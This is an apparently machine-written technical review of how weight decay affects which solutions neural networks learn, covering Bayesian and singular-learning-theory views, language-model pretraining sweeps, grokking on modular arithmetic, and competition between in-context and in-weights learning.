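Wang and Aitchison found that the best λ fell in inverse proportion to dataset size when the number of epochs was fixed. Keeping the prior fixed would require the same scaling, but their explanation was that AdamW's weights should average over a constant fraction of the training data.

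Under AdamW, the implied prior also depends on the batch size. When noise dominates, quadrupling the batch halves the typical gradient size s. If λ is unchanged, this also halves the penalty (λ/2)·s·‖w‖², so decay becomes weaker relative to the loss. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues recommend doubling both η and λ when the batch quadruples, which keeps the penalty constant. They derived the rule to preserve a bound on the final loss and tested it on a language model with 160 million weights.

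### Loss, volume and prior

In Bayesian reasoning, a solution's probability also depends on how many settings of the weights implement it. A solution that tolerates large changes to its weights occupies more volume in weight space and so gets more posterior probability, even if its loss and prior are no better. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, makes this precise for models in which many weight settings compute the same function.

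In a two-weight model whose minimum is a single point, the weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum form a small disc whose area is proportional to ε. If the minimum is a line, as in the French example, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and for small ε this strip is far larger than the disc. In general, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly like ε^κ, where κ is the learning coefficient (written λ in the literature). κ is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip, and a smaller κ means more volume.

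Watanabe's main theorem concerns the free energy, the negative logarithm of the total posterior weight before normalization. Lower free energy means more posterior probability. For a region of weight space around a solution, Chen and colleagues give it approximately as

n·L + κ·log n + constant

The loss term grows with n, the volume term grows with log n, and the prior affects only the constant. If the loss curves in every direction, κ is half the number of weights, and the formula reduces to a standard criterion for comparing statistical models, as *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains. κ is smaller when the best weight settings form a curve or surface.

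At 45 trillion tokens, log n is about 31, so a difference of 1 in κ is equivalent to a difference of only 7 × 10⁻¹³ in loss per token. With a fixed prior, selection would depend first on loss. Between solutions with equal loss, it would depend on volume, and *Programs as Singularities* (2025) notes that the odds increasingly favour the smaller κ as data accumulate. The prior would matter only if volume were tied too. Volume is tied in the French example, where κ is ½ everywhere on the line, so the theory doesn't strongly favour either the tag reader or the word reader.

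A penalty that grows with n changes this order because it becomes part of the loss term and outweighs volume. In the French example, the penalized loss has a single minimum instead of a line of minima, so κ rises from ½ to 1. The theorem assumes a fixed prior, so applying it to plain SGD with constant λ requires treating decay as part of the loss.

Gradient descent may not choose solutions as the Bayesian posterior would. In the toy network of Chen and colleagues, SGD moved from solutions with high loss and low κ to solutions with lower loss and higher κ, the same order in which a Bayesian posterior would prefer them as data accumulated. They offer this as support for the conjecture that changes during training reflect changes in the posterior. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still calls the link between the theory and the solutions that gradient descent selects a central open question.

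AdamW does not exactly match either the penalized loss or the Bayesian posterior. It applies weight decay as a separate step, so the loss gradient need not be zero where training settles, as *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) points out. That point also need not minimize the loss plus a fixed L2 penalty.

AdamW's noise is also far too large to match a posterior. Under the prior that tightens with the data, the posterior for 45 trillion tokens would have a spread of about 0.0000005 along a neutral direction. AdamW's noise floor at η = 0.0001 is 0.022, about 47,000 times as wide. The noise floor depends on η and λ, and the number of tokens determines only whether the weights have had time to reach it. AdamW can therefore fail to separate two solutions even when one would be overwhelmingly more probable under the posterior.

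## What changes when weight decay is varied in language model pretraining?

Researchers can measure the effect of weight decay directly by training the same language model with several values of λ. Most of these experiments compare only the loss. A few also compare the models' internal structure or how well they learn from further training, and these are more useful for judging whether decay selects between solutions.

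### A small model with and without decay

In the 124-million-weight runs described earlier, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on about 3.3 billion tokens of web pages from OpenWebText, with λ set to 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The total decay is about 1.65 for λ = 0.1 and 4.95 for λ = 0.3.

The runs with decay had a higher training loss for much of training but a lower one at the end. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained DeepMind's Chinchilla models, had already seen this pattern. Their final loss was about 0.02 lower with decay, and the advantage appeared only after about 80% of the steps. A reduction of 0.02 means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 2% higher on average.

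D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no gap between training and validation loss at any λ, in this model or in one with 774 million weights, so reduced overfitting can't explain the lower loss. They got the same improvement when they replaced AdamW's separate decay step with an L2 penalty, and again when they used SGD with momentum instead of AdamW.

### Replacing decay with a learning rate schedule

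D'Angelo and colleagues suspected that weight decay helps by keeping the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖, high. To test this, they tracked the ratio during the runs with decay, then trained a model without decay (λ = 0), adjusting its learning rate so that the ratio followed the same course. In float32, this model's loss matched that of the model with decay throughout training, for both λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3.

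They explain the shape of the loss curves with a simple least-squares problem. Part of the error comes from the starting point, which large steps remove faster, and part comes from gradient noise, which large steps make worse. In the middle of a run with decay, the noise keeps the loss high. As the learning rate falls, the noise matters less and the model benefits from having moved further from its starting point. As evidence, they took the models partway through training and continued with a tiny learning rate. Models with a higher loss at that point could still end with a lower one.

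In a fully scale-invariant network, a matching schedule always exists. The step with decay is

w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η·u

Let v be the same weights multiplied by a factor s, which starts at 1 and grows by 1/(1 − ηλ) at each step. Then

v ← v − s·η·u

which is a step without decay and with a learning rate s times as large. If the normalized update u depends only on the direction of the weights, v and w always point the same way and compute the same function. By the end of the run, s is about e^(total decay), or 5.2 for λ = 0.1.

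The decay-free copy therefore keeps whatever selective effect decay has in such a network, including any effect on which mechanism the model learns. In the run with decay, a pattern that the gradients don't reinforce shrinks to 19% of its size. In the copy, the pattern stays the same size, but the new schedule makes later updates up to 5.2 times as large, so the pattern's share of the matrix falls by the same factor.

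GPT-2 is only partly scale-invariant, so the algebra holds only approximately for it. The two models could have learned different mechanisms where the size of a weight does affect the output, and D'Angelo and colleagues compared only the models' losses.

The copy, a decay-free model with the matched schedule, also diverged midway through training in bfloat16. This is the usual format for language model training, and it stores numbers with a 7-bit fraction instead of float32's 23 bits. In another experiment, with sequences of 1,024 tokens and a constant peak learning rate of 0.001, training without decay in bfloat16 diverged late in the run for all three random seeds, and the models never recovered. The same run was stable in float32, as were the bfloat16 runs with λ = 0.1 or 0.3. Lowering the peak learning rate to 0.0006 also prevented the divergence, but the final loss was higher.

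Weight decay lets developers train quickly in low precision without the loss diverging, which gives them a reason to keep it that is unrelated to which solution the model learns.

### Is decay a regularizer in one-pass training?

D'Angelo and colleagues write in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", though they soften "never" to "seldom" in their conclusion. They also acknowledge that they ran no truly large-scale experiments.

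Later work supports most of this for one-pass training. The main qualification is that Han and colleagues found a small gap between training and validation loss that shrinks as λ rises. They measured it by running the finished model over its training data again. This can detect memorization that a one-pass run's running loss misses, because that loss is computed on each batch before the model learns from it. The conclusion changes when data is repeated. Han and colleagues report that *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute* (Kim et al., 2025) found that larger weight decay improves the pretraining loss when models train for many epochs.

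In one-pass training, weight decay lowers the loss under some settings but not others. It did not lower the loss in the billion-weight runs described earlier, which covered 96 billion tokens. If decay mainly raises the effective learning rate, it should help only when that rate would otherwise be too low, which may explain why the results differ.

### The best λ falls with more data, but the best total decay rises

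The largest systematic study of λ is by Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*. They trained about 400 language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion weights on 20 to 1,280 tokens per weight. For each setting, they looked for the best decay time as a fraction of the whole run:

τ = B/(η·λ·D)

where B is the batch size in tokens, D is the total number of training tokens and η is the peak learning rate. They found that the best τ falls roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens per weight. It starts from about 1 at one token per weight.

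Solving for λ gives λ = B/(η·D·τ). If the model, batch size and learning rate stay the same, a longer run on more data needs weaker decay at each step but more decay in total. With four times as much data, for example, the best τ halves, so the best λ halves too. The run has four times as many steps, so the total decay at the best λ doubles.

Bergsma and colleagues raised the learning rate linearly over the first 10% of each run and then lowered it linearly to zero, so it averaged half its peak. With this schedule, their fitted law implies a best total decay of about 2 at 20 tokens per weight and about 18 at 1,280. Six of the eight large runs in the earlier table had a total decay within this range, although four of those six used Muon and the law comes from AdamW. A total decay within the range may still not be the best value for a run's own ratio of tokens to weights.

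The best λ also rises in proportion to the batch size, until larger batches stop adding much new information per step. A larger batch means fewer steps, so each step has to shrink the weights more to reach the same total decay.

The effect on the loss is small. In a model with 610 million weights, Bergsma and colleagues compared the default λ = 0.1 with the best λ at eight batch sizes:

| Batch size (sequences) | Loss with λ = 0.1 | Loss with tuned λ | Gain |
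|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 2.595 | 2.579 | 0.016 |
| 126 | 2.570 | 2.565 | 0.005 |
| 252 | 2.563 | 2.563 | 0 |
| 504 | 2.573 | 2.570 | 0.003 |
| 1,008 | 2.599 | 2.592 | 0.007 |
| 2,016 | 2.649 | 2.637 | 0.012 |
| 4,032 | 2.755 | 2.733 | 0.022 |
| 8,064 | 2.923 | 2.891 | 0.032 |

The default λ was best at the batch size with the lowest loss. The loss varied across repeated runs of the smallest model with a standard deviation below 0.003, so the smallest gains in the table are hard to tell from chance. At some batch sizes, tuning the learning rate η instead of λ achieved part of the gain, including 0.012 of the 0.016 at a batch size of 63. This is consistent with λ and η having overlapping effects. The comparison has no run with λ = 0, so it measures the effect of choosing λ poorly, not the effect of removing weight decay.

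### Many sweeps test too little decay to matter

Han and colleagues trained models of two designs, Llama-2 and OLMo-2, and varied the weight decay coefficient λ from 0 to as much as 10. Values below 0.1 made little difference to the loss. Values from 0.1 to 3 could lower or raise it, and 10 did serious damage.

Their settings explain why the small values had so little effect. The model with half a billion weights trained for only about 9,500 steps, at a peak learning rate of 0.00025. At λ = 0.1, the total decay over the run is about 0.13, so a weight with no support from the gradient keeps 88% of its size. It keeps 98.7% at λ = 0.01 and 99.99% at λ = 0.0001. If a run this short did better with a λ that small, something other than decay would probably be the cause.

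The table below lists two values of λ for each of their settings: the one with the best validation loss and the one with the best performance after fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems. The total decay in brackets is calculated from the published settings.

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Best λ for loss (total decay) | Best λ after fine-tuning (total decay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
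| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 10 billion | 20 | 0.5 (0.65) | 1.0 (1.3) |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 0.5 (1.0) | 1.0 (2.1) |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 80 billion | 20 | 1.0 (3.1) | 1.0 (3.1) |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 30 billion | 20 | 0.6 (1.9) | 1.0 (3.1) |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 140 | 0.1 (under 3.8) | 0.3 (under 11.4) |

The last row has upper bounds because that run kept its learning rate constant before lowering it at the end, and the length of that final phase is not specified. The results are coarse for the four-billion-weight model, where the researchers tried only λ = 0, 0.1 and 1.0, and for the long OLMo-2 run, where they tried only 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0.

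In the OLMo-2 models, the λ that gave the lowest loss fell from 0.6 to 0.1 when the data grew sevenfold, but the total decay at the best λ did not fall in the same way. The law of Bergsma and colleagues predicts that this total rises about 2.6 times, from 1.9 to about 5. Of the values that Han and colleagues tried for the long run, λ = 0.1 gives the total closest to 5.

### Similar losses don't mean similar solutions

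These sweeps support the claim that weight decay at ordinary strengths barely changes the loss, but decay could still change the solution substantially. The loss is an average over every token, and a mechanism that matters for selection may affect very few of them. Suppose two models differ only on one token in 100,000, where one model gives the correct token about 2.7 times the probability that the other does. Their losses differ by 0.00001, which is 300 times smaller than the spread of 0.003 between random seeds, so a comparison of loss curves could easily miss the difference.

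D'Angelo and colleagues trained the same image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset with λ = 0.01 and three different initial learning rates, then lowered all three rates to the same small value halfway through training. The three networks ended with the same training loss and weight norm but different error rates on new images. The loss plus the L2 penalty was therefore the same for all three, so it can't have determined which solution each network reached. The researchers attribute the difference to gradient noise, which a large learning rate and weight decay together sustain during training. The networks made many passes over the data, so the result may not carry over to one-pass training.

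For language models, the most direct evidence comes from fine-tuning. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their models on six datasets of worked reasoning problems, five of commonsense and language questions, and one that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Among models with a reasonable pretraining loss, those pretrained with more weight decay generally did better after fine-tuning, and the best λ was above 0.1 for every model. The researchers call this greater plasticity, meaning the model adapts more readily to new data.

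The model with the lowest pretraining loss was not always the best after fine-tuning. Among OLMo-2 models trained on 210 billion tokens, the one with the default weight decay of λ = 0.1 had a loss of 2.6088. The model with λ = 0.3 had a slightly worse loss of 2.6208 but did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The model with λ = 1.0 also overtook the default after fine-tuning, despite a much worse loss of 2.7064 and a lower average on five standard benchmarks before fine-tuning (56%, compared with 61% for the default).

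Pretraining decay could affect fine-tuning by making the weights smaller rather than by selecting a different solution, since the same learning rate changes smaller weights more in relative terms. To check whether their result depended on the fine-tuning settings, Han and colleagues fine-tuned models that had trained with four values of λ on two datasets, using every combination of three learning rates, three batch sizes and three amounts of decay during fine-tuning, for a total of 216 runs. Models with more pretraining decay still did better, both on average and when each model had its best settings. The learning rates spanned a factor of six, whereas a tenfold increase in λ shrinks the equilibrium norm only about threefold, so smaller weights alone probably don't explain the effect.

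Comparisons between optimizers also show that models can differ in important ways that the pretraining loss doesn't measure. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW and Muon on models of 30 to 600 million weights, pretrained on up to 154 billion tokens. The study kept λ at 0.1 and tuned the learning rates across nearly 600 pretraining runs. Muon reached a lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models reached a lower loss on the new task after fine-tuning and forgot less of what they had learned in pretraining. On a dataset of mathematical questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per weight in the smallest model and at 10 in the largest.

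Li and colleagues also added random noise to the pretrained weights. This raised the loss of the Muon models more than that of the AdamW models, and the difference grew with the amount of pretraining data. Since λ was the same throughout, none of this is evidence about which solutions weight decay selects. The results do mean that a developer who chooses settings by pretraining loss can end up with a model that responds differently to later training, without seeing any difference in the loss curves.

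### Attention matrices and internal representations

Han and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a single property from a model's internal signals, to recognize whether a film review was positive and what topic a news article covered. The probes were generally more accurate on models trained with more decay, at every layer and in all five groups of models, so the information was easier to read out with a simple rule, even in models with similar losses.

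The strongest theoretical reason to expect weight decay to change a language model's internal structure concerns attention. An attention score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) argued in *Weight Decay Induces Low-Rank Attention Layers* that an L2 penalty on the two matrices acts like a penalty on the product's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This tends to push the smallest singular values to zero, leaving a low-rank product that responds to only a few directions in its input.

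Suppose, for example, that the network needs two numbers k and q whose product is p. The sum k² + q² is smallest when k and q have the same size, where it equals 2|p|, so the smallest possible L2 penalty (λ/2)·(k² + q²) is λ|p|.

With plain gradient descent, the loss gradient on k is the gradient on p multiplied by q, so it weakens as q shrinks. As k shrinks, decay on k weakens at the same rate, so the size of p doesn't affect which of the two is stronger. If increasing p by one unit would reduce the loss by less than λ, decay is stronger at every size and p shrinks to zero, whereas an ordinary penalty on p² would only make p smaller.

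AdamW changes this result. In the two-number example, if all the gradient noise on k also passes through q, the noise shrinks together with the gradient. AdamW divides the gradient by the noise, so the normalized update stays the same size while decay weakens. The two balance at a value of k above zero, so p does not shrink to zero. In a real attention matrix, each weight takes part in many directions, and its noise won't shrink like this. The example therefore only suggests that AdamW weakens the tendency towards low rank.

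Weight decay has a measurable effect mainly at high λ. Han and colleagues measured the fraction of a matrix's singular values needed to make up 95% of their sum. In the OLMo-2 models, λ = 1.0 roughly halved this fraction for W_QK, the product of the query and key matrices, compared with little decay, but hardly changed it for the product of the value and output matrices. With the usual λ = 0.1, both products had nearly full rank. Kobayashi and colleagues had found lower ranks in smaller experiments.

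A lower rank is a kind of simplicity, since the matrix distinguishes fewer directions. But it doesn't reduce the number of weights, which is how Carlsmith usually measures simplicity. In the OLMo-2 models, lower rank went along with better results before and after fine-tuning, up to λ = 0.6. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the value and output product and the model's performance both collapsed when λ exceeded 1.0.

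Han and colleagues varied only λ, so they can attribute the changes in fine-tuning performance to decay. They can't say that the lower rank or the clearer representations caused the improvement, because decay changed all of these together. The forgetting experiments of Bordt and colleagues similarly show that decay affects what a model retains, but they don't identify two rival mechanisms that decay selected between.

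### Do the results apply to frontier runs?

The clearest effects on internal structure appeared at λ = 1.0 in runs of 10,000 to 40,000 steps. Large developers mostly use λ = 0.1 for hundreds of thousands of steps. Their models may undergo similar changes if the effects depend more on total decay over training than on the size of λ.

In Han and colleagues' short runs, λ = 1.0 gives a total decay of 1.3 to 3.1. Most of the large runs in the earlier table have a total decay of 3 or more, even with λ = 0.1. If decay changes a model mainly by erasing weights that the gradients don't support, it should erase at least as much in large runs as it did in the short ones.

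If the change depends on decay overpowering weak gradients, λ itself matters, and it is ten times smaller in the large runs. The attention matrices of the finished OLMo-2 model with about a billion weights are some evidence for this, since they still had nearly full rank after much longer training than the short runs. Han and colleagues found somewhat lower ranks at λ = 0.1 in their own longer runs. They suspect the learning rate schedule was responsible, because those runs held the learning rate constant for most of training, while the others lowered it along a cosine curve.

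Larger batches widen the difference because they strengthen weak gradients relative to noise without strengthening decay. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's batches were about 48 times as large as those of the short OLMo-2 runs, which would make AdamW's average response to a weak gradient about seven times as strong. Weight decay in a frontier run at λ = 0.1 may therefore be much less able to override a small difference in loss than in the short runs at λ = 1.0, even though it has more time to move the weights along directions where the loss doesn't change.

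## Where has weight decay been shown to choose between two solutions?

None of the λ sweeps in language models tracked two known competing mechanisms to see which one remained. Researchers have done this in much smaller networks, on tasks simple enough that they know what the competing mechanisms are.

### Memorizing first, generalizing later

In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly but keeps failing on new ones for a long time, then fairly suddenly gets the new ones right too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this in *Grokking*, using small transformers that learned tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Each network trained on some entries of a table and had to fill in the rest. In the best-known run, a network trained on half of the division table was nearly perfect on those entries within 1,000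 steps, but took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect on the others.

The paper also compares ways of helping a network generalize within 100,000 steps. AdamW with weight decay λ = 1 helped most, more than halving the number of examples needed compared with most alternatives. Decay that pulled the weights towards their starting values instead of zero also helped, but less. The paper concludes that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit.

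In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using full-batch AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. After grokking, the network turned each number into an angle on a circle at each of five frequencies, and added the angles with trigonometric identities. Keeping only these five frequencies in the network's output lowered its loss.

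Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure each solution separately. They deleted the five frequencies to measure what the network had memorized, and deleted everything else to measure the rule. In the first 1,400 steps, the network only memorized. From then until about step 9,400, the rule gradually took over on the training pairs and the weight norm fell, but accuracy on new pairs hardly moved. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, after the rule had formed, the memorized part disappeared, the norm dropped sharply, and the network began to answer new pairs correctly.

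Without regularization, these networks never grokked, and with less weight decay they took longer to grok. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also produced grokking. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values did not, at any of the three strengths tried. That penalty favours solutions with few non-zero weights, so it is closer than weight decay to a preference for fewer parameters. Nanda and colleagues speculate that it kept the networks from learning the rule because the rule's computation is spread over many neurons.

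### Outputs per unit of norm

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch by how much weight norm each solution's internal mechanism, or circuit, needs. A network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Once all its training answers are right, it can still lower the loss by making the logits larger, which makes it more confident, but this takes larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits from the same norm. Training can therefore reduce the norm while keeping the logits the same by shifting weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one.

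In Varma and colleagues' toy simulation, the memorizing circuit needs twice the norm of the general circuit to produce the same logits. If logits grow in proportion to norm and the circuits use separate weights, the mixture with the lowest weight decay penalty takes four fifths of its logits from the general circuit, the same split that gradient descent gives in the French example. In a network of several layers, logits grow faster than norm, since doubling every weight in three layers multiplies the output by eight. The general circuit alone then has the lowest penalty. Varma and colleagues proved that both outcomes, a mixture and a single circuit, can occur.

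Generalization is delayed only if the general circuit is both more efficient and slower to learn, so that the network memorizes first. When both circuits were equally fast to learn in the simulation, the network generalized immediately. The general circuit never grew when it was less efficient than the memorizing one.

A general rule doesn't need larger weights when the training set grows, but a memorizing circuit must store each new example. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size, below which memorizing requires smaller weights than the general rule. They tested this on modular addition with one-layer transformers trained on full batches, as Nanda and colleagues had done.

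"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" measured the efficiency of memorizing by training networks on random labels, which no rule can predict. The parameter norm these networks needed to produce a given logit rose with the number of training examples, while it stayed the same for networks that used almost only the general rule. However, efficiency varied widely between random starts, and some memorizing circuits were more efficient than some general ones.

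Varma and colleagues predicted that grokking could reverse, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table until the networks answered every pair correctly, then continued training on only a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, the networks went back to memorizing, and their accuracy on the removed pairs collapsed. The addition rule still gave the right answer for every remaining pair, so the networks did not have to abandon it to fit the data.

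The size at which this happened was almost the same for every value of λ tested. The theory predicts this, because the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient. On this account, weak decay eventually selects the same circuit as strong decay but takes longer, as it does along a loss-neutral direction.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of that size. At least six generalized only partially, including one that answered 83% of new pairs correctly. Networks that had already learned the rule kept partial accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs, less than half of what a new network needed. A network's starting point therefore affects which circuits it finds, and the researchers call the idea of a single critical size an oversimplification.

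In Nanda and colleagues' experiments on addition modulo 53, networks never generalized at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5. This is harder to explain if λ affects only the speed of generalization, though the networks with weaker decay may have needed more time. For addition modulo 401, networks trained on 30% of the pairs generalized immediately at all six values of λ from 0.3 to 8. At λ = 1, networks trained on 5% or 10% of the pairs memorized them and never generalized. In these runs, the amount of data affected the outcome more than the strength of decay did.

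### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked using Adam with no weight decay, so decay isn't necessary for grokking. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent has other tendencies that favour efficient circuits, and that these and weight decay together determine how fast the network switches to such circuits. This would explain why grokking slows as decay weakens but doesn't always vanish.

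Weight decay could seem necessary partly because of rounding errors. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) examines training sets close to the smallest size that allows grokking without decay. Generalization sometimes begins there and then abruptly stops because of rounding in the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. When the right answer's logit is far above the others, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1, and the gradient from that example becomes zero. Learning stalls once this happens for many examples. Decay can prevent this by keeping the logits small, whichever circuit produces them. Its role would then be similar to its role in the bfloat16 runs of D'Angelo and colleagues, where it kept training stable.

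Other explanations of grokking concern the starting weights and the features that a network learns. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) found in *Omnigrok* that training loss stays low as the weight norm grows, while test loss is lowest at an intermediate norm. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data long before decay brings the norm down to that intermediate range. They used this to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. They attribute how dramatic grokking is on arithmetic to representation learning, which means finding a useful internal code for the inputs. But Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without neural layers, so learned features can't be the whole explanation.

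Recent papers still attribute a large role to weight decay in modular addition. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), loss minimization drives the memorizing phase, while decay reduces the number of frequencies the network uses and becomes the dominant force in the last stage. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes decay as a threshold for forming the periodic structure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on neural networks' internal mechanisms, still presents circuit efficiency as an explanation of grokking.

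The evidence best supports a limited role for weight decay. The training data determine whether a general rule needs a smaller weight norm than memorizing, and other forms of regularization can also cause the switch from memorizing to the general rule. In the modular addition runs, weight decay reduces the memorized part of the solution and affects how long the switch takes.

### Copying from context or recalling from weights

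In-context learning, which uses information in the current input, can compete with in-weights learning, which uses information stored during training. This competition doesn't depend on repeating the same training examples. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a task that a network can solve either way. Each training sequence showed eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize it instead. To see which strategy the network was using, the researchers gave it sequences with new labels, where only copying works.

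In one experiment, in-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded over millions of steps, while the training loss kept falling and in-weights learning slowly grew. Adding an L2 penalty slowed the fading. A large enough penalty stopped it for as long as training ran, and in-weights learning faded instead. The researchers inferred that the in-context circuit has the smaller norm. Above a coefficient of 0.0001, the penalty was too strong and in-context learning faded again.

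The effect depended on which weights the penalty covered. In-context learning still faded when the penalty covered only the attention layers, but it faded less when the penalty covered only the feed-forward layers or only the image encoder. The researchers think this is because feed-forward layers store the memorized labels. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) found the opposite effect in a minimal mathematical model that penalized only the attention weight. In that model, in-context learning lasts without the penalty but can fade with it once the network has memorized enough of the data. The penalty can therefore favour either solution, depending on which weights it covers.

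Singh and colleagues suggest that memorizing the labels also gives a slightly lower loss in the long run, because attention never matches the context perfectly. If so, the penalty was strong enough to outweigh a small difference in loss.

Later experiments support the idea that small differences in loss matter. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on a similar task with Adam, and list no weight decay among their settings. In-context learning still faded. A hybrid strategy replaced it, in which the model finds the label in the context that was paired with the image during training. Both strategies used nearly the same second layer, and almost all of the change occurred in the first.

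The researchers then made copying easier by changing the data so that the matching image in the context was identical to the image to be labelled. In-context learning persisted, both in the small model and in a twelve-layer one. In a toy model, they gave one mechanism a small lasting disadvantage in loss, and it formed quickly and then faded. Without the disadvantage, the faster mechanism stayed. So changing the data, without changing any penalty, was enough to decide the outcome.

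In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed which kinds of data lead to each strategy. They found similar behaviour when they fine-tuned a large language model on different collections of prompts, so the competition isn't specific to images of characters.

Hoffmann and colleagues saw a late gain from weight decay in language models. Singh and colleagues (2023) suggested that this gain might come at the point where in-context learning would otherwise have faded. D'Angelo and colleagues reproduced such a gain without decay, so that explanation isn't needed.

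### How much decay did these experiments use?

The table below gives the total decay for each experiment, calculated from its settings, assuming that AdamW multiplies λ by the learning rate and that the semi-grokking run (one with partial generalization) used the default λ.

| Experiment | η | λ | Steps | Total decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues, usual runs | 0.001 | 1 | 100,000 | 100 |
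| Power and colleagues, million-step run | not stated | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Nanda and colleagues, up to the end of the switch | 0.001 | 1 | 14,000 | 14 |
| Nanda and colleagues, whole run | 0.001 | 1 | 40,000 | 40 |
| Varma and colleagues, one semi-grokking run, until it fully generalized | 0.001 | 1 | 18 million | 18,000 |
| Singh and colleagues (2023) | 0.0003 at peak | L2 penalty in Adam | up to 50 million | see below |
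| Singh and colleagues (2025) | 0.00001 | none listed | over 600,000 | 0 |
| Eight disclosed pretraining runs | 0.00005 to 0.00076 at peak | mostly 0.1 | 86,000 to 1.2 million | 0.24 to 32, mostly 3 to 11 |

The total weight decay in the 2023 experiment on in-context learning differs from weight to weight, because the experiment used a penalty and Adam divides the penalty's gradient by each weight's typical gradient size. The learning rates add up to about 267 over 50 million steps. With a coefficient of 0.0001 on the sum of squared weights, decay applied separately from the gradient, as in AdamW, would total only 0.05. For a weight with a typical gradient of 0.001, Adam makes the penalty's pull a thousand times stronger, for a total of about 53. The pull also strengthens as the gradients shrink late in training, which doesn't happen with AdamW. The coefficient therefore can't be compared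 directly with a λ of 0.1 in a language model.

Large pretraining runs have total decay comparable to that of the faster grokking runs. Nanda and colleagues' network needed a total of about 12.6 after it had finished memorizing. A run that Varma and colleagues describe in detail generalized well by step 6,000, a total of 6. Most of the disclosed large runs reach 6 or come fairly close, but only mechanisms present from the start undergo all of that decay. A mechanism that formed at the halfway point would undergo only about 3.2 in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and about 0.9 in Llama 3 405B. A switch can take much longer when the two solutions are nearly equal. The semi-grokking run stayed at about 55% accuracy for ten million steps, a total decay of 10,000, before it generalized fully.

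### Switches during real pretraining

Researchers have begun to look for grokking in language models. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) uses BLiMP, a test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The paper compares copies of a model saved during pretraining to find when the model generalizes to such pairs and how its internal representations change then. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) aims to detect the move from memorization to generalization without a separate test set.

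These studies focus on when generalization appears. Comparing checkpoints from one run can't show whether weight decay caused the change, because every checkpoint was trained with the same λ. Testing that would require several runs that differ only in λ, measuring both mechanisms in each.

Abilities can also appear late and suddenly when there is no memorized solution to replace. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on five-digit addition, with new random numbers at every step. Loss dropped suddenly as the network learned each digit, but training and test loss stayed together, so there was no grokking. When they limited the network to 700 fixed examples, it memorized first and generalized later. They found the same result in two other tasks, including continuing a repeated sequence. A sudden gain in grammar or copying during pretraining is therefore weak evidence that weight decay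 has removed a competing solution.

Switches may also fail to happen. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports that transformers trained on arithmetic reached about 98% accuracy on problems like those in training, but stayed at 0% on a held-out set despite prolonged training. The study suggests memorization may be a persistent local optimum in high-capacity models.

### Which conditions carry over

| Condition | Modular addition | In-context learning (2023) | Frontier pretraining |
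|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of decay | λ = 1 | L2 penalty, up to 0.0001 before it harmed | λ usually about 0.1 |
| Passes over the data | Tens of thousands or more | Under one, but the same images recur | About one |
| Gradient noise | None, because every step uses all the data | Batches of 32 sequences | Large, from many kinds of text |
| Loss during the competition | Near zero | Low and still falling | Well above zero |
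| Rival solutions | Two known kinds | Two known kinds | Many, mostly unknown |

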